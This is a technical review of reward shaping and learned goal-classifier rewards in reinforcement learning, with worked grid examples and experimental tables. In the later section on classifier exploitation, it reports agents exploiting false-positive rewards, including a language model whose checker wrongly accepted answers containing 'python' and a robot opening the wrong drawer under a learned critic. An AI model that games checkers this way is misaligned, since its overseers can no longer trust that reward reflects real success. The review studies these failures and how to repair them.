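With log p as the potential, the agent receives a small reward for standing still, and this reward grows with its distance from the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate this effect for a potential that starts at −1 and reaches 0 at the goal. Summed without discounting, these rewards can reach about 3.2 over a failed episode of 324 steps, compared with about 0.1 over a successful one of 20. Discounting cancels the difference in the full return, but not in the short, rescaled sums that many algorithms learn from.

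When the potential is negative, entering any final state raises it to zero, so pushing the mug off the table gives a shaping reward of 4.61, while a push that doubles p gives only 0.73. Every trajectory that ends has the same total shaping, so shaping never makes throwing the mug away the best policy. Early in training, though, the agent has little experience of what whole episodes are worth, and the immediate bonus can mislead it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted more early deaths for this reason in a grid world with lava, and found more than twice as many with one of their potentials.

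With the logit, the step that lands the mug on the coaster earns a negative reward, 1 − 2.20 = −1.20, if the task reward is 1. Multiplying the task reward by ten makes the reward for that step clearly positive without changing the best policy. Adding a constant c to the potential of every ordinary state also leaves the best policy unchanged, apart from the leftover at a time limit. It lowers the reward for ordinary steps by c(1 − γ) and for the last step by c. A constant large enough to penalize standing still therefore also reduces the reward for reaching the goal.

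Rewarding only increases in Φ, using max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)), avoids negative rewards but recreates the bicycle problem. The agent is rewarded for every rise in Φ and not penalized for the falls, so it earns a positive bonus from any closed loop along which Φ changes. If it nudges the mug back and forth between p = 0.5 and p = 0.6, it earns 0.1 every two steps, for a return of 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 5, which is much more than a task reward of 1.

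### Shaping as a first guess at the values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives another way to understand potentials. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate in proportion to an error, the difference between what it has just observed and what it had estimated. With shaping, this error is

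r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where r is the task reward and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Grouping each potential with its Q-value gives

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

This is the error of an agent without shaping whose estimates are all higher by Φ. If the unshaped agent starts with Φ added to its estimates, and both agents have the same experiences, their estimates always differ by Φ(s). That difference is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that chooses actions by comparing values makes the same choices for both agents. A fixed potential is therefore a first guess at the values, which experience gradually corrects. The equivalence is exact when the algorithm stores its estimates in a table, but Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it for neural networks.

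The ideal first guess is the true value under the best policy, because shaping with it would make the remaining value zero everywhere and leave the agent almost nothing to learn. A goal classifier does not estimate that value. Fifteen steps from success in the earlier example, the value was 0.86, but the classifier's score p might be 0.001.

The equivalence also explains why a reward for staying in place matters. Suppose the initial estimate is −4.6 everywhere and the agent tries an action that changes nothing. The estimate for that action moves toward 0.99 × −4.6 = −4.55, so the action now looks better than untried ones and the agent tends to repeat it. A positive initial estimate has the opposite effect and encourages exploration. Wiewiora notes that when values start below their optimum, the time to first reach a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, while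 optimistic values keep the growth polynomial in deterministic environments. Since log p is never positive, it is a risky potential unless the designer adds a constant. Bahrpeyma cites Müller and Kudenko's experiments with deep networks, in which adding a constant measurably improved shaping.

There is much less theory about how shaping affects learning speed than about how it affects which policy is best. Laud and DeJong, whose work Bahrpeyma summarises, measured the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. When this number is small, learning time depends on the size of a critical region rather than the whole state space. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano (2022) added shaped rewards to a method that explores by seeking novelty. They proved that particular choices of shaping reduce the amount of experience the agent needs, and their experiments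 supported this. But the proof covers only those choices, so it does not guarantee the same benefit from a classifier's score whose slope nobody has checked.

*Autonomous Shaping* (Konidaris and Barto, 2005) describes an early experiment with a learned potential. An agent had to manoeuvre a rod past obstacles to a target, with five beacons sending out signals that faded with distance. It practised in small worlds, where it learned to predict value from the signals, and then used the predictions as starting values in a larger world. Even one practice world significantly reduced the number of steps to the first success. The agent then took slightly longer to settle than one that had started from zero, apparently because it had to unlearn overly optimistic predictions. The predictor was trained on estimated values, though, whereas a goal classifier is trained only on goal and non-goal labels.

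### When the classifier changes during training

Retraining the classifier changes the potential as well. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the cancellation survives if each state's potential dates from the moment the agent visited it:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times of arrival in the two states. The potential added on arrival is then the same number that the next step subtracts, and the total is again minus the first potential. The potential doesn't have to settle down for this to work. What fails is the equivalence with starting values, because no starting value can anticipate later changes.

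Stored experience needs more care because the classifier may have been retrained since a step was recorded. Suppose the mug didn't move during a stored step, and the old classifier scored its state 0.5 while the retrained one scores it 0.2. If the program uses the old score for the state before the step and the new score for the state after it, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.30, even though nothing happened, and no later step cancels the penalty. Computing both potentials with the current classifier gives −0.002. Bahrpeyma approves of this method but cautions that every retraining changes the agent's problem, even though the problem is properly shaped at each moment. The theorems don't cover how well a neural network learns when its target keeps changing.

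Bahrpeyma also reads Devlin and Kudenko's result more narrowly than they do. If the potential depends on the agent's learning history, as it does when the states the agent visits become negative examples, the guarantee applies to a larger process that includes that history and does not automatically carry over to the original task. Retraining the classifier only between episodes avoids much of this difficulty, because the potential is then fixed within each episode and the original theorem applies.

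### Adding to a task reward or replacing it

All these guarantees assume that the designer adds F to R, the task reward. Bahrpeyma's review distinguishes such additions from rewards that replace the task reward, and applies the invariance results only to additions. Most goal-classifier rewards are replacements. Singh and colleagues, for example, used a classifier because they had no other measure of success.

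Rewarding changes in the score instead of the score itself does not bring such a system under the theorem. If R is zero everywhere, all policies are equally good, and they remain so under a shaping reward that follows Grześ's rule, because each completed episode returns −Φ(s₀) whether the mug ends up on the coaster or on the floor.

A designer without a task reward can instead let the final state keep its score. The return is then γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and the first term, which Grześ removes, becomes the entire objective. With Φ = p, this acts like a sparse reward equal to the classifier's score for the final state, and the discount favours reaching a high-scoring state quickly. Holding the mug at the edge forever adds nothing to the return. With Φ = log p the method fails, because the first term is zero both for certain success, where log 1 = 0, and for an episode that never ends.

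Another option is to build a task reward from the classifier, for instance 1 when p exceeds 0.85, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to it. The theorem then applies, but it guarantees only that shaping preserves the best policy for the thresholded reward. If the classifier gives 0.95 to a state where the mug is beside the coaster, leaving the mug there counts as success with or without shaping.

Knox recommends writing an unshaped reward that ranks outcomes correctly before adding any shaping, and keeping the two separate so that the designer can track each during training. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and found that 13 used shaping. They examined eight of those 13 in detail, and none explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward.

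## When is a state that looks close to the goal also few steps from it?

Smoothing makes a goal classifier's score fall gradually with distance from the goal examples. That distance measures how much the descriptions of two states differ, which may not match how many steps the agent needs to get from one to the other. If a raised strip of wood runs across the table between the mug and the coaster, the mug can be 2 centimetres from the coaster and still dozens of pushes away. The slope of the score is useful only where the distance between descriptions roughly matches the number of steps.

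### Two ways to measure distance

A state metric gives the distance d(x, y) between two descriptions of states. The distance is zero only if the descriptions are the same, and it is equal in both directions. It also obeys the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), so a detour through y is never shorter than the direct route. Straight-line distance between coordinates and distance between the pixel values of two images are both examples, and neither depends on what the agent can do.

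Step distance is the smallest number of steps in which any policy can get from one state to another. Yu and colleagues call this temporal distance, as opposed to spatial distance, and consider it the better grounded reward because it reflects the agent's actual progress.

When actions have partly random outcomes, the number of steps to the goal varies between attempts, and its average is the expected hitting time. *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning* (Durugkar, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) defines it for a policy π as the expected value of the first time step at which an agent following π reaches the goal. It is 0 at the goal. In any other state, it is 1 plus the average hitting time of the states that may come next.

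Hitting time is closely related to value. If success earns 1 and each step discounts that reward by γ, a state's value is the average of γᵀ, where T is the hitting time. Durugkar and colleagues prove that in a deterministic system the quickest policy therefore has the highest value, but when outcomes are random, the policy that is quickest on average may not. Suppose one policy always takes ten steps, while another takes two steps half the time and twenty the other half. The second averages eleven steps, but with γ = 0.9 its value is 0.47, compared with 0.35 for the first. And if the mug has even a small chance of falling on the floor and staying there, the expected hitting time is infinite, although the value drops only slightly.

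The number of steps between two states can also depend on the direction of travel. If a gripper can push a mug but not pull it, moving the mug a centimetre forward might take one step, while moving it back takes thirteen because the gripper first needs twelve steps to get around to the other side. The straight-line distance is the same both ways. *Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings* (2022) gives wind and gravity as everyday causes of such differences.

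A quasimetric is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality but may differ between the way there and the way back. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) shows that the lowest cost of getting from one state to another is always a quasimetric. Following the best plan from x to y and then the best plan from y to z is one way to get from x to z, so the best plan from x to z can't cost more. The paper also proves the converse, that every quasimetric is the lowest cost in some decision problem. Step distance can therefore take any shape that the triangle inequality allows, and there is no general reason for it to resemble a state metric.

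### When climbing the score reaches the goal

A score can guide an agent to a goal without matching the step distance. A greedy agent looks at every state it can reach in one step and moves to one with a higher score than its current state. In a finite, deterministic system, it will reach a goal if every non-goal state has a successor with a higher score. The score rises with each move, so the agent never revisits a state. Because there are finitely many states, it must eventually stop, and it can stop only at a goal.

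Any score that falls as the step distance grows meets this condition, because a state n steps from the goal always has a successor n − 1 steps from it. Two examples are 0.5ⁿ and −n. Many other scores also meet it, including some that make the climber take a long detour.

Researchers in automated planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions, have studied this condition in detail. Their heuristics estimate the remaining cost, so a climber looks for lower numbers instead of higher ones. Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, distinguish two versions. The stricter one covers every state that the agent can reach and from which it can still reach the goal. Each of these states must have a successor with a lower estimate, and no such successor may be a dead end. The weaker version, which they call a direct heuristic, covers only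 the states that a climber could visit from the given start, so the score can be flat or misleading elsewhere without affecting the climber.

A direct heuristic exists for a task exactly when the task has a solution, and finding the heuristic is as hard as solving the task. A goal classifier that met the condition would therefore encode a complete route to the goal, which is a lot to expect from training on labels that don't include actions.

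Checking a given score is more practical, at least in a small simulator. Pereira and colleagues follow every improving move from the start until they find a state with no improving successor or run out of time. They had a language model write heuristics for ten planning domains and sent it each failure as a counterexample. The model needed an average of 3.4 attempts per run, and its final heuristics remained direct on nearly all of the larger test tasks.

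A learning agent also explores, so it can sometimes get past a state where a hill climber would be stuck. *The FF Planning System* (2011) describes a planner that does this systematically. When no immediate successor is better, the planner searches outward until it finds a better state, however many steps away. This always succeeds if the task has no dead ends. The search takes longer when the next better state is farther away, as it can be near a wall.

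### A grid with a wall

In a five-by-five grid, with x and y running from 0 to 4, an agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. A wall fills the cells at x = 2 from y = 0 to y = 3, leaving a single opening at (2, 4). The agent starts at (1, 0), and the goal is at (3, 0), just across the wall.

Suppose a goal classifier has learned the logit 2 − 2d, where d is the straight-line distance to the goal. This classifier is excellent by the standards of the smoothing methods, because its logit has the same slope everywhere and its probability p exceeds one half only at the goal. The table shows the shortest route.

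| Moves made | Cell | Straight-line distance | Steps left | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 10 | 0.119 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 2.24 | 9 | 0.078 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 2.83 | 8 | 0.025 |
| 3 | (1, 3) | 3.61 | 7 | 0.005 |
| 4 | (1, 4) | 4.47 | 6 | 0.001 |
| 5 | (2, 4) | 4.12 | 5 | 0.002 |
| 6 | (3, 4) | 4.00 | 4 | 0.002 |
| 7 | (3, 3) | 3.00 | 3 | 0.018 |
| 8 | (3, 2) | 2.00 | 2 | 0.119 |
| 9 | (3, 1) | 1.00 | 1 | 0.500 |
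| 10 | (3, 0) | 0.00 | 0 | 0.881 |

The cells (1, 0) and (3, 2) have the same score, although one is ten steps from the goal and the other is two steps away. To reach the goal from the start, the agent first has to move out to a distance of 4.47 from the goal, and p falls by a factor of more than 100 as it does so.

Of the twenty free cells other than the goal, only the start breaks the local condition, and the other nineteen each have a neighbour closer to the goal. But an agent that always moves to the best neighbour ends up at the start from any of the ten cells left of the wall. A score can therefore satisfy the local condition in 95% of the cells and still trap the agent when it sets out from half of them.

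The nearest cell with a higher score than the start is (3, 1), which is nine moves away, and only one route is that short. An agent that picks one of the four directions at random each time has a 1 in 262,144 chance of following that route, though it could also reach the cell by a longer one.

Whether the best policy goes around the wall depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose the agent receives p at every step and the episode never ends. Waiting at the start earns a discounted total of 0.119 / (1 − γ). Going around earns little during the detour and 0.881 at every step from the tenth onward. With γ = 0.9, waiting is worth about 1.19 and going around about 3.80, of which 3.41 comes from the time at the goal. With γ = 0.75, waiting is worth 0.48 and going around 0.44. The two are equal at a γ of about 0.76, and below that even an agent that knew the whole map would stay at the wall.

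This threshold depends on which score the agent receives. If the reward is log p instead, waiting is worth −21.3 at γ = 0.9 and going round is worth −26.7, so the best policy is to wait. Going round is better only when γ is above about 0.93. The start and the goal have similar rewards, −2.1 and −0.1, but the far end of the detour has a much lower one, −6.9.

If the designer instead adds potential-based shaping to a task reward, the best policy goes round the wall at any γ. But when p is the potential, the first four moves all earn negative shaping rewards. With γ = 0.9, the first move earns −0.049, compared with −0.012 for standing still. Until the agent has reached the goal, the rewards favor staying at the wall.

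### When a heuristic is improvable

In *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) examine what properties a heuristic h(s), a guess at the value of state s, needs to speed up learning. Their method adds (1 − λ)γh(s′) to the reward and lowers the discount factor from γ to λγ, where λ is between 0 and 1. The agent looks only one step ahead and relies on h for everything after that when λ = 0, and faces the original task when λ = 1. They raise λ during training so that the agent gradually relies less on h.

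They call a heuristic improvable if, in every state, the best action satisfies

r(s, a) + γ · (average of h over the next states) ≥ h(s).

In other words, the best value found by looking one step ahead is never lower than the heuristic's estimate for the current state. The classifier's p fails this test at the start cell, where h = 0.119. With γ = 0.9 and a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal, staying put gives 0.9 × 0.119 = 0.107, moving up gives 0.070 and moving left gives 0.016. p fails even though it underestimates the true value of the start cell, which is 0.387, because it is too high relative to the neighbouring cells' scores. When there is no immediate reward, a positive heuristic passes only if some next state scores at least 1/γ times as much as the current one, which is slightly stricter than the climber's condition.

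However, passing the test doesn't mean the slope is useful. Log p is −2.13 at the start, and staying put gives 0.9 × −2.13 = −1.91, which is higher. Any negative heuristic passes this way if the agent can stand still and rewards are never negative.

Cheng and colleagues prove that the error caused by the heuristic h is bounded by two terms. The first is overestimation in the states the agent visits, which improvability controls. The second is underestimation along the best policy's path, where log p does badly because it is lowest in the cells the agent must cross. They also prove that adding a constant to h doesn't change the error, but this is narrower than their conclusion that only the relative ordering of states matters. In the grid, p and log p rank the cells identically but favour different policies at γ = 0.9.

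A distance-based potential can meet a formal condition and still point the agent in the wrong direction. *Quasimetric Value Functions with Dense Rewards* (Valieva and Banerjee, 2024) proves that if a potential is built from a distance that never overestimates the number of steps, the optimal values still obey the triangle inequality. This matters for neural networks designed to represent quasimetrics. In twelve standard tasks, such shaping improved learning in four and did not harm it in any. The straight-line distance in the grid meets the condition, since 2 is less than 10, but the potential built from it points at the wall.

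### Testing straight-line and shortest-path potentials

Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared the two distances while keeping everything else the same. They chose their conditions, measurements and statistical tests before the experiments, and did ten training runs for each condition, 160 in all.

The tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with one opening divides a nine-by-nine grid. In LavaCrossing, lava replaces the wall, and stepping into it ends the episode with no reward. The agent starts in one corner and has 324 steps to reach the opposite corner. The map changes every episode. The agent sees only a seven-by-seven or five-by-five square of cells, and it has no memory.

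All agents learned with PPO for 3 million steps. Some received only the task reward, while others also received potential-based shaping, with a potential of either −d/D or −b/B. Here d is the straight-line distance to the goal, b is the length of the shortest path around obstacles, and D and B are their values at the start. The program computed both from the full map, which the agent never saw.

The main measure is the area under the success curve, which is roughly the average success rate over training. The table gives the mean of ten runs.

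| Task and view | Task reward only | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| LavaCrossing, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| SimpleCrossing, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| SimpleCrossing, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

On LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential beat the straight-line one with both views (p = 0.014 and 0.010). It also beat the task reward alone, though the difference was barely significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499, compared with 0.007 for the smaller). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference compared with the task reward alone. At the end of training with the larger view, success rates were 76% with the task reward alone, 61% with the straight-line potential and 93% with the shortest-path potential.

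After the early part of training, the unshaped agents usually failed by running out of time and seldom died in the lava. In 88% of the episodes that timed out, they had never crossed the lava line. They lacked a way to find the opening, and only the shortest-path potential leads there. On SimpleCrossing with the larger view, agents without shaping already did well, so shaping had little to improve.

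The straight-line potential more than doubled early deaths. In the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 53% of episodes ended in lava, compared with 29% for the shortest-path potential and 23% without shaping. With the smaller view, the figures were 58%, 43% and 19%. This is partly because a negative potential gives a bonus for entering any final state. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gave about 0.5 for stepping into lava and about 0.12 for the best step toward the goal. Both potentials give this bonus, so the gap between them probably comes from the straight-line potential drawing agents to the edge of the lava. Lowering the potential in cells beside lava did not improve learning. The only opening is beside lava, so this change also penalises going through it.

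To see how much the form of the reward matters, Khabibullaev and Dandekar also gave agents a bonus for every decrease in straight-line distance, with no penalty for increases. None of the 20 runs learned either task. The agents moved in loops, and episodes that ran out of time collected total bonuses of 11.0 to 11.5, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 under potential-based shaping with the same distance.

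The shortest-path potential also failed on SimpleCrossing with the smaller view, where three of its ten runs never learned, although every run without shaping did. In the failed runs, almost every training episode ran out of time, and these episodes collected more undiscounted reward (2.51 to 2.77) than episodes that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14). The small reward for standing still far from the goal seemed to be the cause. Adding a constant to the potential turned that reward into a penalty, but two of ten new runs still failed. An agent with such a small view may be unable to predict the values that remain after shaping, or the training software's rescaling of rewards may interfere, but neither explanation was tested.

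These results come from two small tasks and one set of training settings, so the exact numbers may not carry over elsewhere. The straight-line potential also slowed learning on SimpleCrossing with the smaller view (p = 0.002), so the harmless results in Valieva and Banerjee's twelve tasks do not hold for every task. Every shaped agent here also received the true task reward, whereas most goal-classifier rewards replace it.

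### Other agents stuck at walls

An earlier paper, *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019), used the distance to the goal as the reward itself. At the end of an episode, the agent received 1 if it had reached the goal and minus its remaining distance otherwise. Because it received this reward only once, it gained nothing by waiting, and the best policy still reached the goal. But in a maze where a point had to get around walls, PPO failed in all five runs. The agent learned to go down a corridor that ended closer to the goal and never found the way through. A simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze failed in the same way.

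A similar trap appeared in a task without walls. An agent moves over a grid of 13 by 13 pixels, all off at first, and has to reproduce a pattern by switching pixels on. The distance is the number of wrong pixels. The agent never has to increase this number, since it can always walk to a wrong pixel and switch it. Early in training, however, it switches pixels almost at random. If the pattern has ten pixels on, a random first switch is right 10 times in 169. The agent therefore learns that switching usually increases the distance, and it stops switching pixels. The greedy climber's condition guarantees that a good move exists, but this is not enough for a learner with a random policy, which responds to the average effect of an action.

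Their remedy, Sibling Rivalry, runs two attempts from the same start and uses the end of each as a place for the other to avoid. An attempt that ends in state s without success receives

min(0, −d(s, g) + d(s, ḡ)),

where g is the goal and ḡ is where the other attempt ended. The grid example shows how this works. Suppose the other attempt ended at the start cell, against the wall. Ending there too earns −2. Ending at (1, 1) earns −2.24 + 1 = −1.24, and ending at (1, 4) earns −4.47 + 4 = −0.47, so the reward now rises along the detour. The method usually leaves the attempt that ended closer to the goal out of the update, unless it succeeded. With this change, PPO found the goal in all five runs in both mazes. The method needs no map, but the designer must be able to start two attempts from the same state.

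A comparison with simulated drones suggests that the problem gets worse with speed. In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained drones to fly through obstacles using a depth camera. One version based its navigation reward on straight-line distance to the target, and another rewarded progress along the shortest path, computed from a map that was available only during training. Each success rate below comes from 400 flights through eight unfamiliar scenes.

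| Target speed | Straight-line distance | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 51.75% | 62.25% |
| 5 m/s | 35.00% | 67.75% |
| 7 m/s | 21.25% | 56.25% |
| 9 m/s | 0% | 43.75% |

The drone study attributes the difference to places such as U-shaped traps, where the direct line to the target leads into a dead end. A good distance was not enough by itself, since at 5 m/s an added reward for keeping clear of obstacles raised the success rate of the shortest-path version from 67.75% to 94%. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that the drone study did not separate the effect of the distance from that of the reward's form, as their own experiment does.

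### Where the two distances agree

In open space, straight-line distance usually predicts the number of steps to the goal well. If the agent can move in any direction at a constant speed, the number of steps is the straight-line distance divided by the length of a step. On a grid without walls, the agent needs |Δx| + |Δy| steps, where Δx and Δy are the differences between its coordinates and the goal's. This is at most 1.41 times the straight-line distance, and there is always a move that reduces both the distance and the number of steps left. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues that fits this case, a simulated arm had to reach a point with its tip, and the heuristic was based on the straight-line distance between the two. Their method learned the task much faster than the same algorithm without the heuristic.

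Whether an obstacle makes straight-line distance misleading depends partly on its shape. If a drone meets a round pole on its way to the target, sliding around either side brings it closer, so a reward based on distance leads it past the pole. At a flat wall that faces the target, sliding to either side takes the drone farther away, so it can get stuck at the point nearest the target. This may be why the straight-line reward still worked for about half of the slow flights, in scenes that contained many poles and cylinders.

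If the agent has momentum, a state that looks close to the goal can be many steps from it even in open space. A drone 1 metre from the target and flying away from it at 9 m/s may need longer to get there than one 3 metres away and approaching. In MountainCar, a standard test problem that Wang and colleagues also use, an underpowered car has to reach the top of a hill. Nothing is in its way, but it must first move away from the goal, up the opposite slope, to gain speed. A state metric based on position alone gets such cases wrong, and one that includes velocity has to weigh it correctly against position.

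Straight-line distance can also be a reliable guide to the number of steps when a state is very near the goal. In the grid, it is reliable at distances below 2, because every cell that close is on the same side of the wall as the goal. It fails at a distance of exactly 2, where (3, 2) is two steps from the goal and (1, 0) is ten. A classifier whose score varied only within that radius would never mislead the agent, but it would give the agent no slope to follow at the start. Smoothing the classifier more extends the slope further, eventually through the wall. The designer controls how far it extends through the amount of noise or the strength of a penalty, usually without knowing what distance is safe.

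A reward that is reliable only over short distances can still guide an agent along a long route if waypoints divide the route into short stretches. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) reports that a reward based on straight-line distance made a walking robot press against the maze wall nearest the goal. The designers then placed ten waypoints along the known route and rewarded progress from each to the next. In the grid, three would be enough, at (1, 4), (3, 4) and the goal. The straight-line distances from the start to the first waypoint and then from each waypoint to the next are 4, 2 and 4, which add up to the ten steps of the real route. A designer could also train a separate goal classifier for each waypoint, but would have to know the route beforehand.

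In the last case, the state description already encodes reachability. If the classifier's input were the number of steps left instead of the coordinates, the start would be at 10 and the goal at 0, and the output of a classifier with a linear logit would rise with every correct move. Less exact features are enough if every state on the way has some successor that is closer to the goal in feature space. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite an experiment by Kaixin Wang and colleagues in which features that take obstacles into account gave better shaping in MiniGrid mazes than a standard version that did not.

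Features learned from the agent's own experience can still bias it toward the straight-line path. *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) trained a simulated humanoid in a U-shaped maze. When the network compared states by the ordinary straight-line distance between their features, the humanoid ran at the wall, vaulted over it, landed in the goal region and fell, which ended the episode. With features in hyperbolic space, a curved space with more room for branching routes, it walked around the corner and stood at the goal. The number of steps to the goal also depends on the agent's body, since the straight line would be the shorter way for an agent that could clear the wall and land safely.

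Features that place states close together only when they are few steps apart must be learned from data about which states follow which, and goal labels don't provide that data. *Learning Temporal Distances* (2024) derives a quasimetric from such data. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (Yamada, Pence and Singh, 2026) adds constraints based on what the agent can reach within a limited time.

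## How does an agent fool the classifier, and what do fresh negatives repair?

In classifier exploitation, the agent reaches states that the classifier wrongly scores as successes and keeps returning to them for the reward. A wall can also keep an agent from the goal, but that failure can happen even if the classifier labels every state correctly.

### Why training finds the classifier's errors

Reinforcement learning amplifies a goal classifier's false positives but not its false negatives. When an unfinished task gets a high score, the agent learns to repeat the actions that led there, whereas a low score for a finished task gives it little reason to return to that state, and it may find another success that scores better. Suppose a classifier's only errors are false positives, each scored 0.95, on one in 1,000 of the states an untrained agent visits. The classifier is 99.9% accurate on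 the states that agent visits. But in 6,200 steps, the length of the mug training on the real arm, the agent meets about six false positives, and each one makes the actions before it more likely. If the agent ends up spending half its time in such states, the same classifier is wrong about half the states the agent visits.

*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) gives examples of such errors. Its reward model learned from images annotated with the true reward instead of from goal examples, but it had the same weakness. A simulated arm that was supposed to lift a banana-shaped object dropped it and still received a high reward because the gripper had moved out of the camera's view. In a stacking task, the arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects. A two-legged walker held a walking pose without moving.

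An error matters only if the agent can find it and gain from it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews this for language models, which often train on rewards from automatic checks of their answers. When a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a checker made this kind of error only half the time, the model did not exploit it, because the advantage was too small.

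Exploitation can also grow while the success rate rises. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a general-purpose model that estimates the probability of success from eight video frames and the instruction. The table compares the changes over five training runs, in percentage points, with those for a reward based on the simulator's record of the drawer.

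| | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Change with Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Change with the true reward | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result. If training maximises the average reward r minus β times a penalty for departing from the initial policy, the best policy multiplies the initial probability of each attempt by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. When β is large, the policy changes little, and an outcome becomes more common exactly when its mean reward exceeds the mean over all attempts. Before training, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall. Most attempts opened neither drawer and scored low, so training replaced them with both successes and wrong-drawer failures, even though successes scored slightly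 higher on average.

The usual accuracy check did not reveal the problem. Robometer scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but when the failure is a wrong-drawer one, this falls to 54%, barely better than chance. The problem also appeared when the trained policies ran on a real arm. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training with the true reward.

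### Why a fixed set of negatives runs out

Singh and colleagues argue that showing the classifier more failures before training starts prevents exploitation only if these negatives cover the entire state space. Their robot's state was a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels, so no set of negatives could come close to covering every possible state.

The negatives usually come from a policy that can't yet do the task. A randomly moving arm rarely touches the mug, so most of its images show the mug near its starting position. They may never show the mug lying on its side, pushed past the coaster or hidden behind the gripper. The training loss doesn't determine how the classifier scores states that are missing from its training data.

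Collecting ten times as many random attempts mostly adds similar images. Training moves the agent away from states where the classifier has been tested and toward states with high scores. The designer could choose a sufficient set of negatives beforehand only by predicting every trick the agent might discover.

### VICE: negatives from the agent's own attempts

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduces VICE, a method in which the agent supplies the negatives. At each time step, an event such as the mug being on the coaster happens with probability p, which depends on the state and possibly the action. The reward is log p.

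The logarithm comes from the "all" query of Fu and colleagues, in which the event must happen at every step. Given the states and actions, the probability of this over T steps is p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T, and its logarithm is the sum of the rewards, log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T. An agent that receives log p at every step is therefore trying to keep the task done throughout the episode. That suits balancing on a unicycle better than moving a mug, where the agent is penalized for every step it spends moving the mug to its goal.

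The "any" query asks for the event to happen at least once. If B is the probability that it happens now or later, then

B = p + (1 − p) × (average B over the next states and actions).

Either the event happens now, or the agent relies on it happening later. VICE uses log B as the value. Fu and colleagues compared the "any" and "all" queries on a simulated arm that threw a block at a target, using hand-written event probabilities. The average distance from the target was about the same, 0.61 for "any" and 0.59 for "all", but the closest approach was 0.25 for "any" and 0.36 for "all".

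The "any" query can overestimate success when p comes from a classifier, because the formula treats every step as an independent chance. Fifty steps in a state with p = 0.1 give B = 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.995. But if p = 0.1 reflects uncertainty about a mug that isn't moving, classifying the same mug fifty times doesn't make success more likely.

To learn p from examples, VICE trains a discriminator of a particular form:

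D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a|s)),

where π(a|s) is the policy's probability of choosing action a in state s. The program already knows π, so the network only has to learn p. The method then repeats three steps.

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Train D to separate the success examples from these records, with all the records labelled as negatives.
3. Update the policy with the new reward, and return to step 1.

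The logit of D is log p(s, a) − log π(a|s). The first term is the learned reward, and the second favours actions the policy rarely takes, which keeps the agent exploring.

Suppose the classifier gives 0.95 to a mug standing beside the coaster, and the agent learns to leave it there. Step 1 now collects many images of that position, and step 2 labels them all as negatives. No goal example looks like them, so the ideal score for that position falls to zero. The agent loses its reward and tries something else. It may find another false positive, but that one lasts only until the classifier learns from the new negatives. More negatives can't correct the classifier if a failure looks exactly like a success on camera.

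Fu and colleagues tested VICE on three simulated tasks. A point had to cross a small maze, a four-legged "ant" had to crawl to a place 3 metres away, and an arm had to push a cylinder to a target. The offline classifier was trained entirely before reinforcement learning began, on equal numbers of success examples and states from a random policy. The true sparse reward was 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the final distance to the goal under the "all" query, averaged over five runs, with the spread in brackets.

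| Task | Offline classifier | VICE | True sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.35 (0.29) | 0.20 (0.19) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Ant | 2.71 (0.75) | 0.64 (0.32) | 1.61 (1.35) |
| Pusher | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.09 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |

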